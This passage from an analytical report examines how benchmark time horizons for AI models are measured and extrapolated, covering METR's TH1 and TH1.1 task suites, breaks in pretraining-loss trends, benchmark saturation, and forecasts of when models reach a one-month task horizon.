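| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

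According to nostalgebraist, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. A forecaster who sees a second break in the Anthropic series should therefore not multiply that speedup by the first one.

METR has studied the later break using Anthropic's version of the index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI assistance probably drove much of the gain but cites no decisive evidence. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with different sets of models and suggested that Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought a one-time jump as well as a steeper slope. Allowing for a jump reduced the change of slope from 1.9-fold to 1.63-fold. If the two fitted lines have to meet, the fit treats a jump as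 extra slope. This matters for forecasts because a one-time jump doesn't raise the later rate of progress.

### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss appears to have changed slope more sharply than the trend in any capability score. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two line segments with a break in February 2026, excluding OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

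The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit. If the later slope is held at 0.156 a year, that range implies an earlier slope between 0.039 and 0.016. A small error in the earlier slope therefore greatly changes the apparent speedup.

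*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one possible source of such an error. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model predicts. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected series would understate progress around the change. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out text is a small sample. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but the series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

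Even if the measurements are right, the break may not be the start of a lasting trend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the steep segment since February reflects OpenAI catching up, and a line fitted from 2022 through the newest models would better estimate the long-run pace. gw calls this the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

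Data from a second company would help separate the explanations. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their slopes can't be compared directly.

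Capability indices show no matching break. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.3 points between 5 February and 9 June 2026. That is a rate of 18 points a year, or 12 if the period is extended to mid-August, when the record still stood. Both rates are close to the 14 points a year since September 2024 and far below a sevenfold speedup. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, as happened at OpenAI before 2026.

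## How the benchmark and its tasks change the doubling time

When METR replaced its task suite, TH1, with TH1.1 in January 2026, its doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. New models contributed little to this drop. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks and added 73, for a new total of 228. It revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the human time for 26 of them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

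METR fitted the two trends to slightly different lists of models, which could explain part of the change. The eight models of the worked example allow a cleaner comparison, because METR measured all of them both ways:

| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change | Share of the change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | 28% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | 34% |
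| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 5 min | −46% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | 1% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | 4% |

A least-squares line fitted to the TH1 horizons gives a doubling time of 166 days, and one fitted to the TH1.1 horizons gives 131 days. These nearly match METR's own figures, so the difference between its lists of models has little effect on the doubling time.

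The three oldest models account for about three quarters of the change in slope. If only their horizons had changed, the doubling time would have fallen to 139 days. If only the five 2025 models had changed, it would have fallen to 155 days. The two GPT-4 versions steepened the line far more than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5's 55% rise stands out most in METR's comparison.

The old models' horizons probably moved so much because they lie in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, where Fithian found that the time a task takes humans does little to predict its difficulty for an AI. If 4-minute and 8-minute tasks are about equally hard, a model's measured horizon in that range depends heavily on which of those tasks the suite includes.

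TH1 also had few tasks estimated to take people between one and four hours, the range that the frontier crossed in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were only 14. Each makes up 7% of the evidence in that range, so replacing a few of them can noticeably change a model's horizon.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it added them without rigid selection criteria. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity. The 165-day and 131-day doubling times therefore describe two different mixes of tasks, and sampling error doesn't fully explain the gap between them.

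The five record models since 2024, from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, have a doubling time of 113 days on TH1 and 90 days on TH1.1. About 72% of the difference comes from GPT-4o, whose time horizon is 9.2 minutes on TH1 and 5 minutes on TH1.1.

But part of GPT-4o's drop came from METR's testing software, which METR replaced at the same time. METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both the old and new software. Their doubling time is 122 days with the old software and 105 days with the new, mostly because GPT-4o's horizon fell. METR attributes only a small share of the changes in horizons to the software. That is true of most models, but GPT-4o is at the start of this series, where an error affects the slope most.

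A handful of tasks can change the estimated doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the public tasks, mainly because of four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs on those four, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. If Opus 4.6's horizon is lowered by 40% in the trend since 2024 and the other horizons stay the same, the doubling time lengthens from 91 days to 98.

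### Errors at one end of the difficulty scale

Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from public projects. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows 37-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified and 11-fold on METR's tasks, even though both sets consist largely of programming.

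METR mostly gets its human times by timing contractors who have never seen the code. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI instead asked annotators to estimate how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues attributed the shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified to annotators underestimating the easy issues more than the hard ones.

An equal error on every task wouldn't have changed the slope, but an error that varies with difficulty stretches or squeezes the scale. Suppose the recorded time for a task follows

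recorded time = c × (true time)^k

Then

log₂(recorded time) = log₂ c + k × log₂(true time)

The constant c moves the line up or down, while k multiplies the slope and therefore divides the doubling time. To shorten the doubling time from 104 days to 70, k would have to be about 1.5. A task that actually takes 10 times as long as another would then be rated as taking 31 times as long.

That error is modest over a single year of progress, though it sounds large. At 104 days per doubling, the horizon grows by 3.5 doublings in a year, and at 70 days by 5.2. The extra 1.7 doublings correspond to a factor of 3.3. The annotators could have produced this difference by judging the hardest issues in that range correctly and giving the easiest ones 10 minutes when an outside contractor would need 33. The gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code was larger, so a factor of three is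 plausible.

The same reasoning works for any suite. If the true doubling time is 131 days, an error at one end of a two-year series has these effects:

| Error in the human times | Doubling time the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Every task rated at twice its true length | 131 days |
| Easy tasks rated at half their true length, hard tasks correct | 111 days |
| Hard tasks rated at twice their true length, easy tasks correct | 111 days |
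| Hard tasks rated at half their true length, easy tasks correct | 160 days |

### Horizons in other domains

Programming might be unusual, so METR looked for the same trend in other domains. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa estimated horizons from existing results on nine benchmarks and added data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD. Each benchmark's trend includes only the models that set a record on it.

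Kwa fitted a linear spline, a line that can change slope at certain points, instead of a single straight line. Kwa then calculated the doubling time from how long the spline took to rise from the benchmark's shortest tasks to its longest, leaving out the extreme 2% at each end. Each figure therefore covers only the period when the benchmark had tasks of about the right length for the best models.

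On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the horizon doubled about every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. FSD's horizon, measured by the average time between failures, grew the slowest, doubling about every 20 months, or 1.5-fold growth a year.

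On tasks that require operating a computer or web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling these skills were about two years behind. The lag may partly reflect poor tools. On OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, 75% of the examined failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

METR describes each of these trends as noisy, and several depend on assumptions about how long the tasks take people. For the AIME, Kwa assumed that the longest question takes a contestant five times as long as the shortest. He then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant gets the question right, which ranged from 98% on the easiest to 10% on the hardest. The resulting task lengths span a 49-fold range, or 5.6 doublings. If he had assumed a tenfold difference instead of a fivefold one, the range would be 6.6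 doublings and the doubling time would be about two and a half months instead of three.

Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For these, Kwa used the typical value from METR's suite, where the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold each time task length doubles. A 1.8-fold improvement in a model's odds of success therefore counts as one doubling of its horizon. If the odds on that benchmark really change 3.3-fold per doubling, the same improvement is only about half a doubling, and the reported doubling time is about half the true one.

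Kwa could check this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, because its results are also published by difficulty. The borrowed value made the LiveCodeBench trend too steep, since success falls faster with task length there than on METR's tasks. The data also begin with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. Kwa thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better, so the first point is probably too low, which makes the line even steeper.

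METR did not find growth clearly slower than exponential in any domain. But people may tend to build benchmarks for skills where they expect progress soon, and AI companies can easily train models on work that is cheap to run and score. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

### When success hardly depends on task length

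A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder, and on some benchmarks length makes little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR excluded a benchmark from its comparison if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

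A survey of office work falls well below that cutoff and produced one of the shortest doubling times reported. Mertens and colleagues took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what each occupation involves, and had AI models attempt examples of them. Workers with experience of the task rated more than 60,000 responses from 1 to 9. The main analysis counts a rating of 7 or more as success, meaning a manager would accept the response without edits.

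The success rate of frontier models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

The doubling time is so short because task length barely mattered. The estimated curve is

ln(odds of success) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length)

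Making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, so each doubling in length lowers them by 0.27 × 0.301 = 0.081. This raises the odds of failure by only 8%. Raising the success rate from 60% to 70% increases the log-odds by 0.44, which offsets 0.44 / 0.081 = 5.4 doublings in task length. Over 15 months, that is a doubling time of about 2.8 months, close to the published figure.

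On METR's typical success curve, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The same rise from 60% to 70% would then equal 0.74 of a doubling, and the doubling time would be 20 months. The success rate improved only modestly, so a doubling time of 2.7 months, compared with METR's 131 days, does not by itself show that AI is improving faster at office work than at programming.

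The figure is also sensitive to the slope, which is estimated imprecisely. With controls for the workers, occupations and models, the slope ranged from −0.17 to −0.25. At −0.17, the same improvement in the success rate would give a doubling time of 1.7 months. In about half of the occupational groups, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a doubling time has no meaning there.

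Mertens and colleagues also report that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. This describes the same progress without using task length and is the better measure for this kind of work.

Their comparison of older and newer frontier models supports one part of the doubling-time calculation. The success curves had almost the same slope, −0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for models from 2025, so newer models had improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. But larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, so an analyst who let the mix of model sizes change over time would find different doubling times at different task lengths.

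### Saturation

By spring 2026, the best models were too capable for TH1.1 to measure reliably, because it has no task longer than 30 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

At that level, the suite can barely separate two models whose horizons differ by a full doubling. If their horizons were 16 and 32 hours and β were 0.86, a typical steepness, then under METR's success curve they would succeed on 64% and 77% of 8-hour tasks, and on 37% and 51% of 30-hour tasks. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so luck in the choice of tasks typically moves a success rate by about nine points. Testing both models on the same tasks cancels some of this luck in the comparison between them, but not in either model's own horizon.

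When a model is off the top of the scale, the analyst has to decide what to enter for it. Adding Mythos Preview to the five TH1.1 records from 2024 on and Opus 4.6 gives these results:

| Treatment of Mythos Preview | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Left out | 91 days |
| Entered as exactly 16 hours | 94 days |
| Entered as 32 hours | 87 days |
| Entered as 64 hours | 82 days |

If a model's horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours, entering it as 16 hours makes growth look slower than leaving the model out. But dropping every model above 16 hours is no safer, because it keeps only the weaker ones and tends to flatten the end of the line. A censored regression is better than either. It uses only the fact that the horizon is at least 16 hours, so it penalizes a line for passing below that point but not above it.

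New models made the problem worse within weeks. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to what the model could do, but didn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", based partly on additional evidence from Anthropic. A test that doesn't find a model's upper limit can rule out that the model is far below the trend, but not that it is far above it.

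### METR's November 2026 update

In response, METR made its task set harder. The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. It also includes diagnostics of the time-horizon fit, robustness checks and a capability index called the MCI.

According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and their time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of these models.

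A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or 10-fold growth a year. That is shorter than the 131 days for TH1.1 models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for those since 2024. The tasks and the models have both changed, so the longer doubling time doesn't show that growth has slowed since 2024. The 3.6-month estimate fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours in mid-August.

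The result also counts against the quadratic curve for the eight TH1.1 models, which predicted about 630 hours for late November 2026, while the straight line predicted 32. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is close to a working week, the quadratic prediction was too high by a factor of about 16, or four doublings. The differences between the suites would have to be very large to explain that gap.

The new suite's main weakness is that most of its human completion times are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task and METR would have to pay those who did. Random errors in the estimates partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to rate long tasks too high or too low does not. Over two years, a doubling time of 3.6 months is 6.7 doublings. If the longest tasks really take half as long as METR estimates, and the estimates for short tasks are correct, the true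 doubling time is 4.2 months. If the longest tasks take twice as long, it is 3.1 months.

ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in human completion times barely changes the doubling time, but that may not hold for a suite where so few of the long tasks have measured human times.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested work that a computer can't check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

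Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". But a doubling time can't be calculated from a change in grade, and METR has too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore can't be extended to this kind of work.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that models do much worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. The author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. Estimates extended from METR's chart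 were about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

A gap of that size is a little over five doublings. If horizons on everyday work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind METR's. If they doubled more slowly, the gap would keep widening. A comparison at one date isn't enough to estimate the doubling time on everyday work. For that, the companies would need to publish results for successive models on the same kind of work.

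### Doubling times by benchmark

The table converts estimates published in months into days. Rows can differ in their tasks, models and period, so only rows that share a period and a similar list of models, such as TH1 and TH1.1 since 2023, isolate the effect of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Models in the fit | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR TH1 | State of the art | Since 2019 | 196 days | METR |
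| METR TH1 | State of the art | Since 2023 | 165 days | METR |
| METR TH1.1 | State of the art | Since 2023 | 131 days | METR |
| METR TH1 | State of the art | Since 2024 | 109 days | METR |
| METR TH1.1 | State of the art | Since 2024 | 89 days | METR |
| METR's first suite | Frontier | 2024 to early 2025 | 104 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 2024 to early 2025 | About 70 days | Kwa and colleagues |
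| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | Records on each benchmark | Up to mid-2025 | About 60 to 180 days | METR |
| Tesla FSD | Successive versions | Up to mid-2025 | About 610 days | METR |
| WeirdML | Ten records | June 2023 to February 2026 | 146 days | *WeirdML time horizons* |
| O*NET office tasks | Hand-picked frontier list | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 82 days | Mertens and colleagues |
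| METR TH2 | Public frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra | Up to November 2026 | About 110 days | Faisal, on METR's update |

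## Extending the line into the future

A trend line becomes a forecast when an analyst picks a threshold and asks when the line will reach it. The distance to the threshold is a number of doublings, so

time to the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present score)

A common threshold is one month of human work, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often finish their training and start to be useful after about that long.

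In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. A month is 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long, or 4.97 doublings. METR's three doubling times for TH1.1, which differ in their start dates, give these results:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Time from Opus 4.5 to one month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
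| 2024 | 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 |

The choice of start date alone moves the forecast by 17 months.

The forecast also depends on the starting point. The eight-model line gives 281 minutes on Opus 4.5's release date, slightly below the model's own score. Starting from the line delays the 131-day forecast by 25 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 12 hours in February 2026, leaves 3.8 doublings and brings the three dates forward to February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027. The latest model is the better starting point if growth has sped up, but the line is better if that model's score was high by chance.

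### Errors in slope and errors in level

If Opus 4.5's true horizon were 160 minutes instead of 320, the forecast would be one doubling time later, whether the threshold horizon is a month or a century. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so its effect on the forecast grows with the number of doublings left.

Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a one-month horizon would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

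When the forecaster fixes the date and predicts the horizon, the uncertainty also grows the further ahead the date is. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. The horizons predicted from the two ends differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year, 4.9 after two and almost 11 after three.

Even a large change in the trend line's level therefore delays the forecast date by a limited amount. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would delay it by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so a forecaster who means a month of a maintainer's work, not a contractor's, should add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months.

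A gap between benchmarks and real work is more serious if it keeps widening, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does. Extrapolating METR's chart to 1 September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would lag benchmarks by about seven doublings, or two and a half years at 131 days each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which would mean the lag is growing. Four months is a short test, since a 131-day doubling time implies less than one doubling in that period.

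### The next model is less certain than the line

The shaded band on a trend chart usually shows uncertainty about the line. Individual models also scatter around the line, so a forecast for the next model needs a wider interval. Ordinary regression gives a standard error for each, at a future date x₀:

for the line: s√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

for a new model: s√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

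Here s is the typical scatter, which is 0.88 doublings for the eight models of the worked example. The extra 1 under the second root is the new model's own scatter. With eight models, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors each way:

| Date | Horizon on the line | 95% interval for the line | 95% interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6.9 hours | 2.8 to 17 hours | 1.2 to 40 hours |
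| November 2026 | 32 hours | 8.5 to 123 hours | 4.4 to 240 hours |
| November 2027 | 223 hours | 33 to 1,500 hours | 20 to 2,500 hours |

In February 2026, the interval for a new model is much wider than the interval for the trend line, because the scatter of individual models around the line matters most at short range. By November 2027, most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, so the two intervals are closer in width. Both intervals assume that growth stays exponential, so they don't include the differences between forecasts from other types of curve.

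The scatter also affects when the first model crosses a threshold. At 131 days per doubling, a model 0.88 doublings above the line is 115 days ahead of it. If companies release several frontier models a year, one of them will probably reach a one-month horizon before the line does.

### METR's forecast of a one-month horizon

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast an 80% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. If growth instead followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028. They had much less confidence in the second forecast because it rested on six models.

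Kwa and colleagues calculated the intervals by perturbing the data 10,000 times for each source of error and extending the trend each time. The largest sources were the choice of tasks and the random variation between runs. Others included the list of models, the noise in human times and the settings of the statistical fit. The intervals didn't cover a future change in the growth rate or a difference between METR's tasks and real work, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty.

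Horizons have since grown faster than in the main forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every 212 days from there gives 8 hours by 20 November 2026, and doubling every 104 days gives 68 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week from METR's update of that day. If that means 40 hours, the 212-day trend was too low by a factor of five and the 104-day trend was too high by a factor of 1.7.

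The three trends extended from Opus 4.5 reach 40 hours in August 2026 at 89 days per doubling, December 2026 at 131 days and June 2027 at 196 days. The same METR result falls between the first two dates and at least seven months before the third.

No published horizon has reached a month yet, so the forecast's interval could still turn out to be right, but only if growth slows sharply. A 40-hour horizon is 2.1 doublings short of one month (167 hours). If growth had dropped back to 212 days per doubling on the day of the update, the horizon would reach one month around the end of January 2028, before METR's interval begins. If the new suite also overstates horizons by a factor of two, the date moves to the end of August 2028, still slightly before the interval.

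### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026 that combined a trend with judgment. The longest horizon was then about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Each point of the forecast implies a doubling time, counting from Opus 4.5's release:

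| Point in Cotra's forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 254 days |
| Median | 24 hours | 178 days |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 134 days |

Two weeks later, METR released TH1.1 and estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. Cotra's 80th percentile was therefore close to METR's new central estimate. Extending the trend since 2024, with its 89-day doubling time, would have given a time horizon of about 115 hours.

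By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach the forecast's median. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The measurement of Opus 4.6 alone couldn't justify so large a revision, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth from 5.3 hours at the January median's rate would reach only 19 hours by the end of the year. Cotra also relied on evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest tasks at least once, and that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler to precise specifications, projects that would take people weeks or months.

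A horizon of about 40 hours in November is 1.7 times the January median and close to the 80th percentile, which supports Cotra's view that the median was too low. The March guess now looks too high. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports, the horizon would grow from 40 hours on 20 November to about 52 hours by the end of December, so reaching 100 hours would take a new model far above the trend. METR changed its tasks in between, so neither comparison is exact.

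Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would stay useful for tasks of several weeks. One person has to do a typical one-hour debugging task from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects divide cleanly, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any size, and its horizon would suddenly become much longer. Cotra expected dividing projects this way to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project well might take two months.

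METR's definition treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Many real software projects fall somewhere between that case and a task that can't be divided. How METR classifies these projects will affect horizons above a week more than it affected the shorter horizons used to fit the trend.

The human task times used in TH1.1 also go no higher than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty for an AI rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. But a one-month horizon is 2.5 doublings past the longest task in that data.

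### A test on models left out of the fit

To test a forecasting method without waiting for future models, an analyst can hide the newest models' scores, fit the line to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden scores. Ho and colleagues did this with their capability index, fitting a line to the record-setting models available at the start of September 2024 and extending it over the following year.

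The line slightly underestimated the later models. Ho and colleagues think this was because of reasoning models, which set every record after the cutoff. They chose a cutoff just before that change, so the test shows how well the method works across a known break rather than in a typical year.

Their estimates of growth before and after the break give a rough idea of the error. They put the break in April 2024 and estimate growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. A forecaster who started at the right level and used the earlier slope would have been 0.34 units too low after a year. The actual error was probably different, because the September data already included several months of faster growth.

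A difference of 0.34 units on the index is about half the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, that difference multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.34), or about 3.5, so an error that looks small on the index can be large in hours of human work.

A stricter test would also rebuild the index using only the benchmark results available in September 2024, since later results can change the scores of earlier models. It would repeat the process for many cutoff dates, including some in periods of steady growth.

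Ho and colleagues also forecast that the index, growing at 0.55 units a year, would reach about 4.4 in October 2028. They convert that score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The first figure is closer to their 17, so they probably count every hour in the week. A 168-hour week is 4.2 times as long as a working week, a difference of 2.1 doublings, so confusing the two could move a forecast date by nine months at 131 days per doubling.

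The same formula gives a date for METR's threshold of 167 working hours, which corresponds to a score of 3.74. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, and at 0.55 units a year the remaining 1.09 would take about two years, so the index forecast is August 2027. That is a month before the forecast that starts from Opus 4.5 and uses a 131-day doubling time. The interval on the slope alone gives dates from March 2027 to January 2028.

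### Changes in the causes of growth

A line fitted to scores and dates contains no information about why the scores rose. Kwa and colleagues named three causes that could change the growth rate:

- **Training for long tasks.** Companies had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. This could keep growth fast, or it could be a one-time gain that runs out.
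- **Computing power.** The training compute of the most impressive language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. Kwa and colleagues doubted that it could keep growing like that for another five years and expected some slowdown, partly offset by better algorithms.
- **AI doing AI research.** They expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up the rest of the way to one month.

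Horizons have now reached tens of hours. METR thinks the third effect probably explains most of the roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for that speedup as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further speedup. The public can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

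A forecaster can turn such findings into scenarios. Starting from 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches one month in early July 2027. The date moves to mid-March 2027 if growth is twice as fast, and to mid-February 2028 if it is half as fast. The forecaster then uses judgment to give each scenario a probability.

Working out a date for each scenario is safer than averaging the growth rates first. Suppose the three scenarios have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The average growth rate is 1.125 times the present one, and at that rate the trend line reaches one month in 201 days. The average of the three waiting times is 255 days, because the slow scenario adds more days than the fast one saves.

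A forecast could also count the same speedup twice. The 3.6-month doubling time already includes models from 2026, so it may reflect some of the help that AI gave their developers. Anthropic's speedup also doesn't carry over directly to METR's chart. If the 89-day doubling time since 2024 had halved after Opus 4.5, the horizon would have reached one month in early July 2026, but in November it was still about a week.

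Forecasts based on judgment can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Greenblatt recalled having found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. They were based on larger training runs and more reinforcement learning. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 138 minutes on TH1, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. Training had increased as expected, but this sped up progress only moderately.

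Some forecasters replace these adjustments with an explicit model of how AI research responds to computing power and automation. METR's progress report for December 2025 to February 2026 mentions one by a METR researcher, which estimates the time until AI research is almost fully automated. Other people can see and change the assumptions in a model like this, but forecasters still have to judge how much research speeds up when AI does more of it.
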